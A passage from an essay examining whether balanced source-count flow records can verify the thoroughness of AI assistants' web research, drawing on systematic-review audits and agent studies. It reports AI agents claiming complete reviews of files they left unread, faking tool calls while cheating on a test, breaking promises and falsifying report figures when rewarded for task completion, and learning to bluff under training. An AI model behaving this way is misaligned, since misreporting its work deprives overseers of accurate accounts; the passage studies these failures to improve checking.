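The screening equation is now 46 − 23 = 23, the retrieval equation is 23 − 3 = 20 and the eligibility equation is 20 − 15 = 5. Every residual is zero, but the counts make the answer look better researched than it was.

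A flow record with honest errors can also balance. If 30 of the repeat hits in Run 1 had not been logged, the flow record would show 458 records identified, 70 duplicates removed and still 388 screened. There would be no residual, because the 30 hits would be missing from both the identified and duplicate counts.

The same goes for hits that the software never fetched. In the first round of Run 1, the search agent took only the first page of results for each query, although OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, reported between 18,336 and 94,521 hits per query. (Those totals are inflated because OpenAlex also matched words in the full text.) Leaving out the unfetched hits is defensible, since Rethlefsen and Page advise teams that plan to look at a fixed number of Google results to report that number as the number identified. But the equations would still hold if 18,000 hits were added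 to both "identified" and "removed for other reasons", so a balanced record doesn't show how many of the available hits the software fetched.

The trial balance in double-entry bookkeeping has the same problem. Bookkeepers record every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the trial balance checks that total debits equal total credits. Luca Pacioli described a similar check in 1494. The totals still match if the bookkeeper omits a transaction, enters £12 instead of £21 on both sides, or records fuel as postage. They also match if two unrelated errors cancel out. The missing repeat hits in the Run 1 example are like the omitted transaction, and a page listed as outdated when it was off topic is like fuel recorded as postage.

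In bookkeeping, a plug is an unsupported figure that someone enters to make the books balance. The line "removed for other reasons" could easily hold one. Entering 5 there would have balanced the diagram with 209 screened records, whether or not anybody had removed five records.

### A comparison with the GRIM test

Researchers who look for errors in published papers use a similar check on averages. The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), by Brown and Heathers, works because whole numbers add up to a whole number. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the example of ten patients with whole-number symptom scores and a reported mean of 56.47. Their scores would have to add up to between 564.65 and 564.75, and no whole number lies in that range.

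GRIM gets weaker as samples grow. With 100 or more people and a mean reported to two decimal places, some whole-number total nearly always produces that mean. The counting identity doesn't weaken with size, since one missing page leaves a residual of 1 whether the record covers 40 pages or 40,000. It does need exact counts, so it can't be applied to a figure like "about 300 results". Someone who invents a mean may not think about which totals are possible, but anyone who fills in a flow diagram can see that the boxes are supposed to add up. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of honesty for a flow record than for the mean of a small sample.

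Both tests give false alarms when the checker assumes the wrong unit. Critics applied GRIM to experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, treating each participant's rating as one whole number, and found several impossible means. The researchers replied that each rating combined two or three scores. With the divisor corrected, some of those means became possible. Subtracting counts of reports and expecting the result to match a count of studies is the same kind of mistake. The 2026 commentary recommends reporting a GRIM failure together with the test's assumptions, and a flag on a flow record could similarly read "these counts do not add up if they are all counts of pages".

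### The boxes that Run 1 left out

Run 1's counts balanced partly because its diagram was incomplete. The diagram omitted the number of potentially eligible reports that the team could not get, a count that Page and colleagues consider essential. Yet open-access full text was available for only 56 of the 100 included studies.

If the system had sought the full text of all 150 records that passed screening, it would have failed to retrieve at least 44 of them, leaving at most 106 to assess. After 50 exclusions, at most 56 could remain, but the flow record lists 100. Filling in the missing boxes this way would therefore give a residual of at least 44.

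This is because the system decided many cases without the full paper. For the 48 borderline records in the first round, the conductor fetched 41 abstracts and read two PDFs. Including a study based on its abstract isn't dishonest, and Cruz and colleagues disclose both the omitted boxes and the figure of 56. But a PRISMA reader takes "assessed for eligibility" to mean that somebody read the report.

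The system had also tried to download the papers before the curator screened anything. It sought 388 reports, in the literal sense, and obtained 181. These numbers don't fit a template that puts retrieval after screening. An assistant whose software loads every page before the model receives the snippets would have the same problem, and it needs different equations that follow the order of its software's steps.

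An omitted box can mean that the count was zero, that nobody recorded it, or that it would have looked bad. A flow record should therefore always print the box, with a zero or the words "not recorded". If the box says "not recorded", a checker can treat the equation as untested instead of assuming a zero.

Readers can learn from a balanced record when authors fill in these boxes. *Palliative and end-of-life nursing care in Saudi Arabia* satisfies all four equations, and its counts show that the team could not get 100 of the 114 reports it sought, so the conclusions rest on the other 14.

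### One identifier and one fate for each source

A stronger test uses lists instead of totals. The search software gives every hit an identifier, such as "query 2, result 7", and the record lists each identifier under exactly one outcome: duplicate, filtered out, removed for another reason, dropped based on the snippet, failed to load, dropped after reading, or used.

A program can then compare the record with the retrieval log. The record must contain every hit in the log exactly once, and no other hits. It must also identify the hit that each duplicate repeats. The log must show that every page marked as read loaded, and the pages marked as used must be the ones that the answer cites.

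If every hit has exactly one fate, the counts balance, but they can also balance when some hits have two fates and others have none. Suppose a record of five hits, A to E, lists A and B as dropped on the snippet, B and C as dropped after reading, and D as used. The totals are 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so the record balances, even though B has two fates and E has none. Errors of this kind occur in practice. In PARIS's second run, the final dataset was only two records short of the decision log, but Cruz and colleagues found that three records were missing and one duplicate had been added.

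The test is only as reliable as the identifiers used to match records. PARIS compares records by their number on the preprint server arXiv, then by DOI (the permanent code that publishers give an article), then by the first 100 characters of the title. An earlier version started with the DOI and missed a duplicate, because one preprint can have different DOIs in different databases. PARIS also flags duplicates instead of deleting them, so a person can undo a false match.

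Under PRISMA's item 16b, reviewers need to name an excluded study only if it might seem to qualify. Haddaway and colleagues want readers to be able to look up what happened to every record. They warn that publishing a full database export may breach copyright or the database's terms of use, and suggest a list of DOIs as one alternative. For an assistant, a list of web addresses would serve the same purpose.

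The list for the heat pump answer would have 60 rows. No rater will read them all, but software can check them and show the rater only the rows that fail the check. The software can confirm from the log that three pages failed to load and that the model received the text of twelve, but somebody has to open the pages to find out whether four of those twelve were really outdated.

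## The case that a record can add up and still mislead

In October 2026, researchers in Barcelona revised their systematic review of breathing exercises for asthma, and the number of included studies went from six to fifteen. The original counts had added up. The table gives the figures from Crespo-Lessmann, Vélez-Segovia and colleagues (2026), *Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma*, and the sums they must satisfy.

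| Stage | Original count | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Records identified | 3,819 | 3,807 from databases + 12 from other sources |
| Records after removing duplicates | 2,941 | 3,819 − 878 |
| Records excluded on title and abstract | 2,563 | |
| Reports sought | 378 | 2,941 − 2,563 |
| Reports not retrieved | 306 | |
| Reports assessed | 72 | 378 − 306 |
| Reports excluded | 66 | 28 + 12 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 7, by reason |
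| Studies included | 6 | 72 − 66 |

The figure of 878 duplicates comes from subtracting one reported total from the other, so the removal equation had to hold. The other equations also held, though they could have failed.

### What the authors found when they checked

One of the trials that the team had excluded as paediatric, Evaristo 2020, had enrolled adults aged 30 to 65 and met the review's criteria. Three other trials also met the criteria but were absent from the review without any recorded reason. The authors then ran a new PubMed search with the original search terms and publication dates, and found five more.

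The exclusion list had other faults. The team couldn't get the full text of six of the 66 excluded papers, so those six belonged under "reports not retrieved". One of the seven excluded reviews came out in July 2025, four months after the reported end of the search.

Moving the six unavailable papers to the correct box gives 312 reports not retrieved, 66 assessed, 60 excluded and 6 included. This version also balances, so checking the equations can't show whether it or the original is correct. Crespo-Lessmann and colleagues don't publish a corrected flow. They no longer have the decisions on individual records, and they warn against correcting the counts "from arithmetic alone".

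A careful reader should still have worried that the team failed to get 306 of the 378 reports it sought (81%), even though the counts left no residual. Some of the missing trials may have been among those 306, but without a list nobody can tell.

### Two more reviews with balanced counts

In *Timing of First Systemic Antibiotic Administration and Risk of Deep Infection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a later first dose of antibiotics makes infection more likely after an open fracture, where the broken bone is exposed to the outside. Their flow record starts with 24 entries from two saved lists. They set aside three reviews and three conference or companion entries, which left 18, and then excluded two more, which left 16.

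The authors say this arithmetic doesn't show that anyone obtained all 18 full reports, or that the 16 met the criteria. Only 12 of the 16 compare patients treated before and after some time limit. The review is about adults, but one report covers patients aged 13 to 70 and another covers ages 1 to 89. The team prepared searches for nine databases and registers but has no complete record of the results.

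The paper labels the diagram a reconstruction, leaves missing counts blank instead of entering zeros, and states that "No report has been added merely to reconcile a total". Readers learn more from these disclosures than from the fact that the counts add up (18 − 2 = 16).

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping AI agents' plans safe, has a more complete flow. It reports 89 records, 18 duplicates, 71 records screened, 47 papers assessed and 38 included. The counts for each exclusion reason add up at both stages. But the authors kept only the totals, so they can't name the nine papers they excluded at the full-reading stage. Three of the nine were conference abstracts "without accessible content", so the survey seems to repeat the asthma team's mistake of counting unavailable papers as assessed.

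In September 2026 they repeated their searches, and three authors screened the 37 records returned. All three accepted ten papers that predated the original search and were missing from the survey. All three also rejected three papers that are in the survey, although one of these authors had originally accepted them.

The original search included a safeguard against missing papers. Extra searches for 22 systems and authors by name returned 18 hits, all of which had already been found. The flow shows these as 18 records found and 18 duplicates removed. Those counts balance and look reassuring, but the search had still missed ten papers.

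Three reviews whose authors rechecked them and found problems show several ways a selection can go wrong while every residual stays at zero. Each of these could also affect an AI answer, though three such reviews can't show how common the problems are.

### Sources that the search never returned

A page that no query returned is missing from the number identified and every later count, so its absence can't stop the counts from adding up.

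AI agents miss many documents this way. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked three agents to find every matching document in ten large collections, for example all the medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. About one document in twenty was a match. Two OpenAI models running in Codex, the company's coding tool, found 62.8% and 69.6% of the matches on average. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.9%, but used more than 30 times as much text.

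The agents had little trouble recognising a match when they saw one. On samples of 100 documents, half of them matches, they scored 93% to 94% on a measure that combines how many matches an agent finds with how many of its picks are right. On the full task, the best score was 64.4%. The Codex agents mostly searched with text patterns they had written, so they could miss a paper that described the same reaction in other words. They rarely mentioned that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

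Zhang and colleagues could measure what was missing because they had the right answers in advance. Someone who asks an assistant about heat pumps does not have them, and the number of queries and hits is only a rough guide to what the search missed. Forty hits from four nearly identical queries may cover less of the topic than ten hits from two different queries.

### False and vague reasons

Filing a trial of adults under "paediatric" doesn't change the total number of exclusions. A vague reason is even harder to catch than a wrong one. The largest category in the asthma review, with 28 of the 66 reports, was "Wrong design or ineligible intervention study". The exclusion file gave examples by author and year, which isn't enough to identify a specific paper, and several of the examples were also too old for the review. An assistant that writes "not relevant" beside most of its dropped pages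 would create much the same problem, because the label fits nearly any page and gives a rater who disagrees no specific claim to disprove.

### Which side the missing sources favoured

A count gives every source the same weight, but in the asthma review, the nine missing trials were importantly different from the included ones.

| Main comparison | Original six studies | Nine added trials | Findings of the added trials |
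|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care or a waiting list | 4 | 3 | All three favoured breathing exercises |
| Relaxation, aerobic exercise or a sham device | 0 | 4 | One favoured breathing exercises; three found no significant difference in quality of life |
| Another breathing technique | 0 | 2 | No significant difference |
| No comparison group | 2 | 0 | |

A treatment can easily beat usual care, because people who get extra sessions and exercises may feel better whatever the exercises are. The nine missing trials included all those that compared breathing exercises with another activity. One of these was Evaristo 2020, the trial wrongly listed as paediatric. In that trial, 34% of the patients who did aerobic training cut their days of rescue medication use by more than five, compared with 8% of those who did breathing exercises.

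Nothing suggests that the team left these trials out on purpose, and four of the nine supported its case. The revised review still concludes that breathing exercises may improve quality of life compared with usual care, but it describes the evidence as mixed when they are compared with other active treatments. The original counts would have been the same if the missing trials had all agreed with the included ones.

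### Whether the model read and understood a page

In a flow record, "read" can only mean that the software delivered text from a page to the model. That text may have been only part of the page, and the model may have missed an important sentence.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured both problems with files instead of web pages. They gave twelve models review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and planted one to four defects in each set of files. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it reached the model. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. A flow record would list every file in those runs as read.

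Even when the model had received every line needed to spot a defect, it reported the defect only 83.2% of the time. When some of those lines were missing, it reported the defect 1.8% of the time. An assistant could similarly overlook a contrary result on a page it had received in full, and the page would still count as one source read.

A retrieval log does help with a cruder mistake. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing failed searches, includes a type of failure in which the agent trusts a title or snippet without opening the source. If the agent then cites that source, comparing the answer's citations with the log will show that it was never opened.

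### Whether the answer follows from its sources

A model can also read a page and then cite it for a claim the page doesn't support. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) examined investment reports written by AI research tools and found that readers could not verify 10–20% of the claims from the citations. One report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the date as 3 November. That page exists and loads, so it would still count as one source used.

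Another report supported a true statement about a $35 billion takeover by citing a page that had apparently never existed. The log would have helped here, because it would contain no successful request for the page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations that don't support the claim. It quotes earlier tests for the second fault, in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

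The counts don't help a rater check whether a page supports a claim, and researchers have not automated all of the checking either. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows a claim to its citation, then to the passage, and then checks whether the source is reliable.

### What a model learns if balanced records earn a reward

The faults so far could all be honest mistakes, but training could also produce dishonest ones. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its flow record balances, without comparing the record with a log. A model that counts honestly will sometimes slip, perhaps by counting one page twice, and lose the reward. A model that makes up its numbers can always earn it, since it can choose most of them freely and compute the rest to make the record balance.

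Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training favours a bluff of this kind. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and software checks the input. If it answers "correct", it gets a reward of *b* with no check, so bluffing on a buggy program always earns *b*. An honest attempt earns *r* if the input makes the program fail, which happens with probability *p*, and so averages *pr*. Their basic prediction is that honesty survives training if *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

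The prediction held up fairly well in their experiments, which used small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing. Runs below 1 usually did, unless the model's honest attempts improved fast enough to overtake the bluff. Some programs are correct, and rewarding the model for saying so pulls it towards answering "correct" on buggy ones too. Early in training, the condition is therefore closer to *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of that pull. The pull weakens as training goes on, so runs just above 1 tended to drift towards bluffing and then recover.

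Bottman and Oblomkov didn't train models on flow records, but their basic comparison applies here. Suppose an honest record balances 90% of the time, an invented one balances every time, and both get the same reward when they balance. The honest record's average reward is then 0.9 times the invented one's. More careful counting can bring that ratio closer to 1 but never above it. A developer could give a larger reward to records that match the log, in this case at least 1.12 times as large, but it would be simpler to let the software do the counting.

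A model that learns to bluff may still represent the right answer internally. In one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the right answer from the internal activity of models that had stopped giving it.

Evidence from a much larger model also suggests that training can make honesty depend on what the model expects to be rewarded for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about its grader, the program that scores its work. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others that it rewards honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool on a coding task, but it could finish the task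 only by breaking that promise.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. These results come from one training run of one model, but falsifying figures in a report is very close to what a sceptic fears would happen with flow records.

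Taking the counts from a log prevents the model from inventing them, but it doesn't remove the incentive to look thorough. If raters prefer answers with wide searches, a model can run a dozen pointless queries, open twenty pages and ignore them all, and every number in the record would be true. The model would also write the reasons for dropping pages, which are the part of the record that software is least able to check.

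### Evidence that models misreport their work

Models already give false accounts of what they have done, even when nobody asks for counts. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, the prompts asked each model to report how it had scoped its review. In 67.9% of the runs, the model left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower in everyday use, but the problem occurs there too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, found that 10.3% of the reports involved an agent that misrepresented its own actions. Logs can also contain false entries. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging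 Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A retrieval log is therefore good evidence only if the model cannot write to it.

### Checking a random sample of the dropped sources

Supporters of the flow record have a good reply to many of these objections. The assistant can list every source it dropped and why, and somebody can check a random sample.

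If the assistant wrongly dropped a share *p* of the listed sources, a randomly chosen source has a 1 − *p* chance of having been dropped correctly. The chance of finding no mistakes in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 10% and *n* = 20, that is 88%.

| Share of drops that were mistakes | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
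|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

The formula assumes a long list, and the odds of finding a mistake are better on a short one. The invented heat pump answer dropped 41 pages. If four of those pages were dropped by mistake, checking 20 of the 41 would find at least one of the four 94% of the time.

Sampling can expose false reasons directly, and it may also show the checker that the dropped pages mostly disagree with the answer. It makes bluffing less likely to work, since a model that invented its reasons for a tenth of a long list would get past 20 competent checks only 12% of the time. But sampling requires a list of the dropped pages. The asthma team and the LLM-agent survey kept only totals and a few examples, so their exclusions could not be sampled.

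The method is weak when mistakes are rare but important. The asthma review excluded Evaristo 2020 at full text. Suppose the other eight missing trials were all among the 2,563 records it excluded on title and abstract, which nobody can now confirm. Only 0.3% of those exclusions would then have been mistakes. Twenty random checks would have had about a 6% chance of finding one, and the team would have needed about 800 checks for a 95% chance. Yet those eight trials would have more than doubled the size of the review.

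For the same reason, even if 20 checks on a long list find no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It makes sense to check a larger share of the pages that the model read and then dropped than of the pages it dismissed on a snippet, since they are fewer and more likely to matter. In the heat pump example there are only seven, so a checker could open them all.

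The checker can also be wrong. If a checker recognises only half of the mistakes, 20 checks of a list with 10% mistakes will find at least one 64% of the time instead of 88%. People disagree about borderline cases, as the three raters of the LLM-agent survey did on five of their 37 records. Models can also rely too heavily on what they are told. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judging another agent's data analysis. It made 30 tool calls, discovered that the agent had analysed an invented table of 12 rows instead of the real tables, one of which had 300,024 rows, and scored the work 25. When the prompt told it that the work was complete, it stopped after 11 calls and scored the work 95, although it had noticed that the data looked like a sample. A model that checks dropped pages should probably see each page before the assistant's reason for dropping it.

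Sampling the dropped sources also can't reveal a claim that misuses a cited page, or a page that the search never returned. To find a missing page, somebody has to search again, preferably with different queries. The asthma team's second search found five trials that the review had missed, but it did not return Ritz 2014, which the authors had already identified and added.

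## How often records fail to add up, and whether anyone notices

Checking a record's arithmetic takes about a minute, while rechecking a sample of dropped sources can take hours. Even the quick check is worth doing only if records fail it often enough to matter and nobody else already catches the failures. Systematic reviews have had a standard flow diagram since 1999, but no published audit seems to have counted how often its numbers are wrong, so the error rate is unknown.

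### Audits that looked for missing boxes

Vu-Ngoc, Elawady and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of flow diagram in systematic review and/or meta-analysis*, came closest. They randomly selected 200 articles published from January 2004 to August 2015 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Of these, 154 were systematic reviews or meta-analyses, and only 78 of the 154 had a flow diagram. The share with a diagram was 28% up to 2009, the year PRISMA came out, and 59% afterwards. Three assessors scored each diagram on 16 yes-or-no items.

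| Missing from the diagram | Share of the 78 diagrams | What a reader usually can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of records identified | 12% | The removal equation |
| Records left after removing duplicates | About 50% | The removal equation |
| Number of full texts excluded | 26% | The eligibility equation |
| Reasons for excluding full texts | 45% | Whether the reasons sum to the total |

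So in about half of the diagrams, at least one of the equations had a number missing. We don't know whether the numbers in the rest added up, because the scale measures only completeness, and a diagram with a wrong number in every box would still have got full marks.

Fuller diagrams tended to come with better reviews, but the link was weak. Diagram scores had a correlation of 0.32 with scores on AMSTAR, an 11-point checklist for a review's methods, so one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

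An older audit mentions arithmetic in passing. Hind and Booth (2007), in *Do health technology assessments comply with QUOROM diagram guidance?*, examined 87 reviews from a British programme that assesses treatments for the National Health Service. They found 43 diagrams, of which only 20 showed how a number of citations had turned into a number of studies. A diagram may confuse readers, they remark, "when there are clear discrepancies in totals in different boxes". Presumably they had seen some, but they don't give a number. (Their own abstract puts the 20 diagrams at 43% of those they found. It should be 46.5%, as in their table.)

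The programme had required a diagram since February 2004. Of the 32 reviews in the sample from 2004 and 2005, 12 had none, although some of these may have been well under way when the rule came in. If editors overlook a missing diagram that often, they probably don't reliably catch a subtraction error in one.

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) used language models to check adherence in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*. But adherence again depends mostly on whether authors report an item, so a wrong total can still count as reported.

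Even an audit of the arithmetic would miss some of the errors, because authors adjust their numbers before they publish. *Updating search strategies for systematic reviews using EndNote*, a guide to repeating searches with reference-management software, warns that when a team sets aside the records it has already seen, the old and new records may not sum to the new total. Databases add older papers, change publication years and revise their subject headings, and Google Scholar reorders its results. For the published diagram, the guide recommends "backward correction", which means starting from the final total and adjusting the earlier numbers to fit. This isn't meant to hide anything, but a diagram corrected this way will always balance, so an audit won't find the original mismatch.

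### Failures that reached print

The brain tumour review, whose diagram fails all four equations, came out in a journal in September 2025. The sums inside its boxes are correct: 923 database records and 56 from registers make 979, and the three kinds of removal make 402. The errors are all between boxes. One of them may have arisen because somebody typed the number of included studies into the exclusions box. The diagram lists 31 reports excluded as irrelevant, 16 for not being systematic reviews and two for lack of full text. Together these make 49, which is every report assessed. Without the first reason, 18 exclusions remain, and 49 − 18 = 31, the number of studies included.

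The inconsistent counts in *A systematic review of the hybrid machine learning models* were a sign of problems elsewhere in the paper. The abstract gives 25 included studies, the results section gives 31, and the answer to one of the research questions refers to "all 20 papers". According to another answer, 62.5% of the papers discuss one popular method, but no whole number of papers out of 20, 25, 27 or 31 gives that percentage. The abstract and the methods section both list the databases the team searched, and the two lists have no database in common.

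A second failure is harder to interpret. *Scientific Evidence in Public Health Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, starts with 4,442 articles, removes 2,208 duplicates and excludes another 1,710 as off topic. That leaves 524, but the review continues with 940, a residual of +416. It ends up analysing 741 articles, more than the 524 that should have remained two steps earlier. Perhaps it counted 416 articles twice, once as duplicates and once as off topic. That would explain the residual, and the selection might be sound, but a reader can't tell without the list of articles.

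Complicated flow records can also add up. *Clinical challenges and technological breakthroughs in helminthic therapy for diabetes*, on treating diabetes with parasitic worms, has a dozen counts in two streams. The database stream ends with 117 articles and the citation search with 47, for a total of 164. This matches the 163 studies and one new report that the authors say they included.

These examples can't show how often records fail to add up. The first two are included because they fail, and nobody knows how many diagrams one would have to read to find two more.

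### Referees and corrections

Referees catch some faults before publication. In the third round of *Peer Review of “Supporting Technologies for COVID-19 Prevention”*, a referee noticed five articles in the box for studies from a previous version of the review, although there was no previous version as far as the referee could tell. The referee suggested moving the five to the box for databases or the box for websites. Either move would make the diagram look right, but only the authors could know where the articles had come from.

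Other faults are corrected after publication. *Correction* (Saramantos, Kyrgidis and colleagues, 2026) amended a review of injections for jaw joint disorders. The original text listed 30 full texts and 20 exclusions: two conference abstracts that duplicated other publications, ten trials without a control group, four reviews and four articles on other topics. The corrected text leaves out the two abstracts and lists 18 exclusions.

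The reasons sum to the total in both versions, so adding them up would not have revealed the mistake. The number of reports left changes from ten to twelve. The notice doesn't give the number of studies in the review or explain what happened to the two abstracts. My guess is that they described trials already in the review, in which case the twelve reports may cover ten studies, and the original mistake was to count extra reports as exclusions.

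The other correction, *Correction* by Rosa, Furtado and colleagues (2026), concerns a review of children's physical activity and fitness. Two counts and the number of databases in the review's results text disagreed with its abstract, search section and flow diagram. The authors kept the diagram's values, which they describe as "the arithmetically consistent ones": 5,497 − 1,797 = 3,700, then 3,700 − 3,673 = 27, and 27 − 14 = 13. They also removed an editing note left in one of the diagram's boxes, which peer review and proofreading had missed.

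The corrected paragraph gives the number of records from each of six databases. Three returned zero, including SportDiscus, which specialises in sports research, and this is odder than the original mistake. SportDiscus may have nothing on children's fitness and motor skills that matched the search, but a mistyped query would also return zero, and the counts would still add up.

Both notices state that the scientific conclusions are unaffected, and neither states who found the errors. It may have been a reader or an author. Corrections are a poor guide to how many errors go unnoticed, because they are published only after someone finds an error.

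### Counts written by language models

The best evidence on AI-written counts comes from PARIS, the multi-agent review system whose first run supplied the earlier worked example. Cruz and colleagues examined all the files from both runs. Run 2, in October 2026, reviewed research on automating systematic reviews, and four of its files give conflicting counts of the papers it included.

| File | Included papers |
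|---|---|
| Summary by the curator, the agent that screened the records | 114 |
| The curator's table of papers by theme | 117 |
| Decision log | 125 |
| Final dataset | 123 |

The curator wrote the first three of these, but they don't match, apparently because it wrote its totals without counting the entries in its own log. The last gap arose because two accepted papers went missing when another agent built the dataset.

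PARIS has a reviewer agent that is supposed to catch this. At least in the current release, its checklist includes whether the PRISMA counts agree with the decision log, and it must treat any mismatch as critical. In Run 2 it missed the four conflicting totals and recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions. It asked for a note on publication bias and a statement that the review was not preregistered. Cruz and colleagues found the conflicting totals by comparing the files themselves.

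The reviewer and the curator were the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have made the problem worse. Developers who use models as raters could run into it too, but they can easily fix it with a few lines of code that do the subtraction and show the rater the result.

The larger problem in Run 2 was missing records, which subtraction would not have exposed. The search agent read results through a web tool that cut off long pages, so for most queries it captured only the first five or six records. It also discarded off-topic records without logging them, which is partly why Run 2 appears to have included 94% of the records it screened, compared with 26% in Run 1. The discarded records are also missing from the number identified, so they create no discrepancy between the counts.

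Even the published account of Run 2 doesn't fully add up. It describes about 137 unique records, among which the curator confirmed 15 duplicates. That should leave about 122, but the decision log has 133 scored records, and a difference of 11 is large for an approximate count. The curator may have counted some duplicates that were no longer among the 137, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

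### Recounting from the log

The counts in Run 1, which the conductor took from the decision logs, did not drift in this way. This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test, because Run 1 also used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a different topic.

Recounting didn't prevent every mismatch in Run 1 either. One agent counted 13 studies of chatbots from before large language models, and two others counted 19, because they defined the category differently and the dataset had no column for it. A script also looked up the number of included studies in the first round's report (79) instead of the combined report (100). The script crashed, but if it had returned a plausible wrong number, that number could have gone straight into the manuscript.

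The recounting rule is also an instruction that a model can skip. Cruz and colleagues propose moving the consistency checks into ordinary code. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes another automated review system that already does something similar for statistics. Its manuscripts take effect estimates directly from the statistics program's output files, so the model never retypes them.

If this remedy is applied to an assistant's flow record, and software produces all the counts from one complete log, the residuals should always be zero and a rater who checks them is testing the software. A rater can learn something about the model from this check only if the model wrote the counts.

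### Other tests of AI-written reviews

Other recent evaluations don't report how often the flow counts were wrong. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft 20 reviews on two questions about liver disease, and a second model graded them against PRISMA 2020. The results sections, where flow counts belong, earned an average of 68% of the available points on one question and 75% on the other. The drafts misreported sample sizes and effect estimates, and several included findings that didn't exist. A model that gets a trial's sample size wrong when given the paper may well get the number of excluded papers wrong too, but Zou and colleagues didn't score those counts separately.

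*Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI products from early 2025 with a human review of a prostate cancer treatment. The human team had narrowed 4,362 references to 18 studies. Given the same search task in April 2025, Gemini found 13 of the 18 and returned nothing else. Grok found eight and added a paper that doesn't exist. These models are long out of date, but an arithmetic check would miss an invented paper from any model, because the paper would add one to both the records identified and the studies included, and the flow would still balance.

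Xue and colleagues compared ReviewPilot's screening decisions with those of two human annotators on 87 biomedical records and 90 from human–computer interaction. They also corrected three of the values ReviewPilot had extracted from papers. Neither check covered the counts in its flow diagrams.

In *YouRA* (2026), human auditors checked 270 passages that an automated tool had flagged in research papers written by three AI systems, and confirmed 203 of the flags. Only 15 of those were mathematical errors, compared with 92 invented methods, 64 faked results and 32 citations to nonexistent work. The tool may be worse at finding mathematical errors than other faults. But if AI-written reviews have a similar mix of faults, checking that the numbers add up would miss most of them.

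### What a residual is evidence of

Run 2's failure can be traced further than the others described here, and it involved both carelessness and lost records. The error in the brain tumour review looks like carelessness, and the public health review may simply have counted some articles under two headings. None of these failures gives good reason to suspect that anyone made up the numbers. Someone who invents a whole flow will probably make it balance, so a rater who sees a residual should first suspect sloppy counting and ask for the log.

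It is a separate question how much the residual should lower the rater's opinion of the answer itself. In the brain tumour review, the sums were wrong and the rest of the reporting was also poor. In the review by Rosa and colleagues, the wrong numbers were in one paragraph, and the diagram had the correct ones. Only a larger, unselected sample could show which case is typical.

### An audit that would settle the rate

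Such an audit would cost little by the standards of medical research. Two people would copy every count from a random sample of recent diagrams, and a program would apply the equations that fit each diagram's layout and classify the diagram as balanced, unbalanced or untestable. If 10% of 300 testable diagrams failed, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The audit could start quickly with the 78 diagrams that Vu-Ngoc and colleagues collected, but the margin would be closer to seven points, and some of those diagrams lack the necessary numbers.

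Finding out whether the failures matter takes more work. The auditors would need the screening logs for the unbalanced reviews and a similar number of balanced ones, and would recheck the selections without knowing which group each review came from. If the unbalanced reviews had wrongly excluded no more studies than the others, a residual would indicate little more than a typing error. Many teams won't have kept their logs, as the asthma review showed. For reviews that use AI, Zabaleta and Lin found that authors report the information needed for an audit inconsistently.

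Journals could measure how many errors get past referees by putting a wrong count in some of the diagrams they send out for review, with the authors' consent, and checking how many of those errors the referees point out.

It is easier to measure how often records fail to add up for AI assistants than for reviews, because a developer can keep every log. The developer could give an assistant several hundred questions, have the model write a flow record for each answer, and have software write another from the log. The share of model-written records that don't add up is the failure rate, which nobody has measured for reviews. The developer should also count the records that add up but disagree with the log, since a rater who could check only the arithmetic would wrongly pass them.

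## What can be counted when an assistant searches the web

Comparing a model's record with a log is useful only if both count the same things from the same starting point. This is fairly easy for a database search, which returns a finite list of entries. A web search returns snippets, pages and parts of pages, often through several layers of software, and each layer could produce a different total.

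### Hits, snippets, pages and passages

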